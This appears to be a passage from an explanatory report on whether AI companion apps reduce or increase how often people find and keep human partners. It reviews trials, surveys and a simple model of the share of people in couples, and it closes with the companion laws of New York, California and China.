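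In the search model used earlier to explain choosiness, a woman who spends effort worth 8 points on each look at a new man holds out for one worth at least 60 out of 100. If she also has an AI companion that she values at 50 and would give up for a boyfriend, her search doesn't change, because she still expects to do better by looking.

If the companion then improves until it is worth 70 points to her, her expected gain from looking at one more man falls to (100 − 70)² ÷ 200 = 4.5 points. That is less than the 8 points of effort, so she stops dating.

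People who find dating hardest would stop first. If a shy woman loses 18 points each time she looks, she would settle for a man worth 40, so even the companion worth 50 would be enough to stop her from looking. This is the most worrying version of the hypothesis because companions could have almost no effect on dating for years and then a large one once they became good enough for many people to stop looking. Studies of today's companions would give little warning of that change.

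In the model, the woman must choose between an AI companion and a human partner, but many people have both. An AI companion also can't share the rent or raise a child, so someone who wants a family may enjoy having one and keep dating.

### The case for practice

The practice hypothesis is about people who are single because they are afraid to approach anyone. Suppose a man hasn't asked a woman out in three years because he expects to be turned down. If talking to a companion gives him the confidence to ask three women a year, and each has a 10% chance of becoming his girlfriend, his yearly chance of finding a partner rises from zero to 27%. That could be well worth the few hours a week he spends with the companion.

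Users describe something like this. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) cites research in which users said companions helped them rehearse ways of coping and stay calm around other people. It also cites several studies in which people felt less isolated after using companions, especially those with few friends or a lot of social anxiety. In the search model, these people would be the first to stop dating, so the two hypotheses make opposite predictions about them.

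The main weakness of the practice hypothesis is that confidence gained with an AI companion may not carry over to people who can say no. A companion that always responds with interest gives users who fear rejection no experience of it, and it won't tell them when they talk about themselves too much. A program designed for practice could do both, but users might enjoy it less, and a company that earns money from long conversations has little reason to build it.

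AI companions could replace human partners for some people and lead others towards them, or have both effects on the same person at different times. A student might use a companion to get over a breakup, then find months later that she no longer bothers to go out.

### What have randomized trials found?

AI companions seem to make people less lonely in the short term. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard, in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a further week-long test, people felt less lonely each day after talking to the companion.

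However, a stranger is not a demanding comparison. The same review describes a study in which texting an AI companion daily reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen human peer daily. People in the human group had first met briefly in person, which may have helped them.

*Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) distinguishes companions' immediate effects on loneliness from their longer-term effects, which explains some of the conflicting findings. Companions relieve "state" loneliness, meaning how lonely someone feels at the moment, but heavy and dependent use may still make a person lonelier over months if it replaces human contact.

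Longer trials have found little benefit or harm. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people either chat with Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in social health or relationships with other people. Replika users who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it had more influence on their relationships with family and friends.

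Fang and colleagues (2025), at MIT and OpenAI, ran a four-week trial with 981 adults. They randomly assigned each person to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or a more expressive one, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. The assigned format and topic had only small and inconsistent effects. But people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialized less with other people.

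That last result, the one people usually quote, is a correlation. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot, but participants chose how long to talk, so people who were becoming isolated for other reasons may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one makes people more or less lonely than not using one.

In trials with 3,532 people, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, adjusted a language model's internal activity to make its behavior more or less relationship-seeking. This may be the trait that matters most in a companion. People liked the moderately relationship-seeking versions best and became most attached to them. After a month of use, the researchers found no benefit to people's psychological or social health. This counts against the practice hypothesis, although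 the model was not designed to help anyone practice.

None of these trials reported whether anyone went on a date, found a partner or broke up. The closest measures were time spent with other people and the quality of existing relationships. The other measures were loneliness, attachment and mental health.

They were also too short to detect an effect on partnering. If single people have a 20% chance of finding a partner in a year, about 2% will find one in a month, or around 9 in a group of 500. If AI companions halved their chances, 4 or 5 would find one, and a difference that small could easily be luck.

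A year-long trial would be enough to test whether AI companions change the share of single people who find a partner. With about 200 single people given a companion and 200 asked to do without one, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a fall in that share from 20% to 10%. To detect a rise from 20% to 25%, they would need about 1,100 people in each group. The trial should be larger than these figures, which assume that everyone follows instructions, because in practice some people would stop using the companion and others would get one anyway. Kirk and colleagues' trial would have had enough participants if it had lasted a year and most of them had been single.

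### Following users for a year

In an observational study, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI between September 2024 and September 2025. About twelve months later, 439 of them answered again. By then, 108 had stopped using it.

People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and over time they used them more for companionship and disclosed more about themselves. This also happened among people who had not come for company. For example, someone who starts with a fantasy game may end up discussing a divorce with the same character.

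At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues see this as support for displacement, in which time with the chatbot replaces time with people. The link was weak. People whose use was one standard deviation more intensive spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and the researchers estimate that this lowered their well-being by only about 0.02 standard deviations.

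The direction of causation is also uncertain. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen since the first. Someone who moved to a new city in the meantime may have lost touch with friends and then turned to the chatbot. Adjusting for well-being a year earlier helps a little, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot use or the loss of contact came first.

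At the start, 59% of the participants were in a romantic relationship, compared with 48% of those who answered the second survey. Single people were more likely to answer the second survey, which would lower the share even if nobody had separated. The study doesn't report how many participants found or lost a partner over the year, which would have been the most useful result for the question of who pairs up.

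Fike describes another twelve-month study, published in Psychological Science in 2026, in which people who turned to chatbots for companionship later reported more loneliness. This is consistent with chatbots displacing human relationships, but also with the simpler explanation that people turn to chatbots when their social lives are getting worse. Loneliness is also a poor measure of whether people have or find partners, because it can push people to date and many people in couples are lonely.

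The Wheatley Institute's 2025 survey can show even less about cause, because the researchers asked about AI use and depression at the same time. More than half of the men who used AI for romantic or sexual purposes were at risk of depression, almost twice the rate among other men. Among women who used AI in this way, the rate was over 60%. Depression could be a result of using companions, a reason for using them, or both.

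### When the user already has a partner

Most companion users had a partner in the surveys that recorded relationship status. The share was more than half among Zhang and colleagues' original participants and 53% among people who reported an AI romance in the Vantage Point survey. Neither sample was random, so the true share could be quite different. Even so, enough users have partners that companions could affect breakups as well as new relationships.

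*Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this question, surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. It comes from the Wheatley Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage. About 15% said they often chatted with an AI that acted like a committed romantic partner. The figure was nearly 18% among men and just over 17% among married people.

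These numbers are hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that only 7% of all adults under 30 used chatbots for any kind of companionship. The sample also looks unusual because about 15% of respondents described themselves as mostly or completely homosexual, far more than in national surveys of young adults. The researchers screened out bots and people who gave the same answer to every question, but a quota sample from online panels can still contain many careless or atypical respondents.

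Some of the report's figures are also inconsistent. Its summary gives 68% as the share of regular users who find it easier to discuss their feelings with the AI than with real people, while its main text gives 88%. The share who had only experimented with an AI companion is 20% to 30% in one place and 34% in another.

Willoughby and colleagues compared the 9% who often both chatted and role-played with an AI companion to everyone else, adjusting for age, sex, education, sexual orientation and religious attendance.

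| | Regular companion users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Highly stable relationship | 28% | 42% |
| High-quality communication | 74% | 82% |
| Highly satisfying relationship | 57% | 49% |

The report describes the first difference as a 46% lower likelihood of being in a stable relationship, but that figure is the fall in the odds. The probability falls by a third, from 42% to 28%.

The report's summary goes further and links companion use to a higher chance of breaking up or divorcing. Everyone surveyed was in a relationship, so the study didn't observe any breakups. It measured stability with a score based on three questions. Scales like this usually ask how often people have thought their relationship was in trouble. Such thoughts are a warning sign but often don't lead to a separation.

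The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the companion use or the unstable relationship came first. A woman whose boyfriend no longer listens to her may start talking to an AI companion, but her relationship would have been unstable even without it.

The higher satisfaction is puzzling, and it appeared only in the question about physical intimacy. Regular users also reported more sex with their partners, more masturbation and more pornography use. They may simply be more interested in sex. Some respondents may also have chosen high answers to any question about frequency, which would make them look like heavy companion users who often have sex and often think about leaving.

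Users report using AI companions both as substitutes for people and as practice. Among users in relationships, 68% believed the AI enhanced their human relationships, and 54% said it replaced particular ones. The same person might do both, practicing an apology on a companion one evening and talking to it the next to avoid his wife.

Among regular users of AI companions who have partners, 30% said their partner knew nothing about it. Among frequent users who were hiding their use, 69% said it was important that their partner not find out how much they used AI companions. They have some reason to worry, since 24% of adults in the Talker survey considered flirting with AI to be cheating, and 36% of Gen Z respondents considered it a dealbreaker.

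Attitudes like these can also make it harder for single users to find a partner. According to Axios, two in five singles in Match Group's June 2026 survey said they would refuse to date someone who used a companion app, rising to 51% of women aged 18 to 24. If a user told every potential partner about the app and 40% of them lost interest, his yearly chance of finding a partner could fall from 20% to about 12%, even if he was just as keen to meet someone. Most users can avoid this by not mentioning the app, but they would then face rejection later, when a partner finds out.

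In Pew's 2026 survey, 72% of chatbot users said that chatbots neither helped nor hurt their relationships with other people, while 13% thought they helped and 15% thought they hurt. These answers cover all chatbot use, most of which is not for companionship.

### How much could companions change the number of couples?

In the earlier formula, the share of people in a couple is f ÷ (f + b), where f is the yearly chance of finding a partner and b is the yearly chance of splitting up. If f is 0.20 and b is 0.10, the share is two-thirds.

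Suppose 10% of people use AI companions and nothing changes for everyone else. If companions halve the rate at which users find partners, the share of users in couples falls from 66.7% to 50%. The share for the whole population is 0.9 × 66.7% + 0.1 × 50% = 65.0%. The table shows other hypothetical cases.

| Effect on users | f for users | b for users | Users in a couple | Everyone in a couple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
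| None | 0.20 | 0.10 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| They find partners half as often | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| They find partners more often, through practice | 0.25 | 0.10 | 71.4% | 67.1% |
| Their relationships end more often | 0.20 | 0.15 | 57.1% | 65.7% |
| They find partners half as often and lose them more often | 0.10 | 0.15 | 40.0% | 64.0% |

Even a severe effect on users changes the overall share of people in couples by only a few percentage points, because most people don't use AI companions. Using Pew's figure of 4% for the share of people who use them, instead of 10%, halving users' chances of finding a partner would lower the share in couples from 66.7% to 66.0%. That drop would be hard to detect in national surveys. If a third of people used companions, the same effect would lower the share to about 61%.

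A third is possible for the next generation. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) found that half of Americans aged 13 to 17 used AI companions regularly. Surveys of teenagers can overstate use for the same reasons as surveys of adults. But many of these teenagers will have talked to a companion before they have a first boyfriend or girlfriend, and no study has followed such teenagers into adulthood.

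The calculation leaves out the people whom users would otherwise have dated. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone turns to an AI companion, the people around them lose that person's company. If a man stops dating, the woman he would have met may find someone else or stay single. In the worst case, none of these would-be partners finds anyone, and the drop in the share of people in couples roughly doubles. If 10% of people used companions and were half as likely to find a partner, that share would in that case be about 63%.

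Such losses could differ between men and women. If 15 of a town's 100 single men and 5 of its 100 single women stopped looking, 85 men and 95 women would remain. At least 10 women would then have nobody to pair up with, assuming everyone wanted a partner of the other sex. The survey gaps between men and women suggest a smaller imbalance, but they don't show who stops dating.

Selection could also produce the second row of the table even if companions had no effect. Suppose the people who download companions are shy and have a yearly chance of finding a partner of only 0.10. Half of them will be in couples, compared with two-thirds of other people, exactly as if the companion had halved their chances. A survey that finds more single people among companion users therefore can't show whether companions lowered their chances or people with lower chances chose companions.

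### What do companion laws require?

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Companies must have a way to detect when users express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and must refer those users to crisis services. They must also tell users at the start of a conversation that they are not talking to a human, and repeat this at least every three hours while it continues. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

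California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide and on telling users that the companion is AI if they could reasonably mistake it for a person. The three-hour reminders apply only to users the company knows are minors, and must also suggest a break. Companies must take steps to keep the companion from showing minors sexually explicit images or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue.

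Neither law deals with whether adults find or keep human partners, so a company can comply fully with both even if its users give up dating. The reminders are unlikely to affect this much, since nearly everyone who uses Replika knows that it is software.

China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personalities. The draft would bar companies from designing a service to replace social interaction or make users dependent. Companies would have to watch for signs of emotional dependence, step in when they found them, and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use such services for emotional companionship.

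Only one of these provisions, the ban on replacing social interaction, relates to whether people find partners, and it does so indirectly. It covers what a company intends, but a popular companion could keep people from dating even if nobody planned it. To find out whether this happens, a regulator would have to require companies to ask a random sample of new users whether they had a partner, and ask them again a year later. Neither of the two American laws requires this, and the Chinese draft didn't either.
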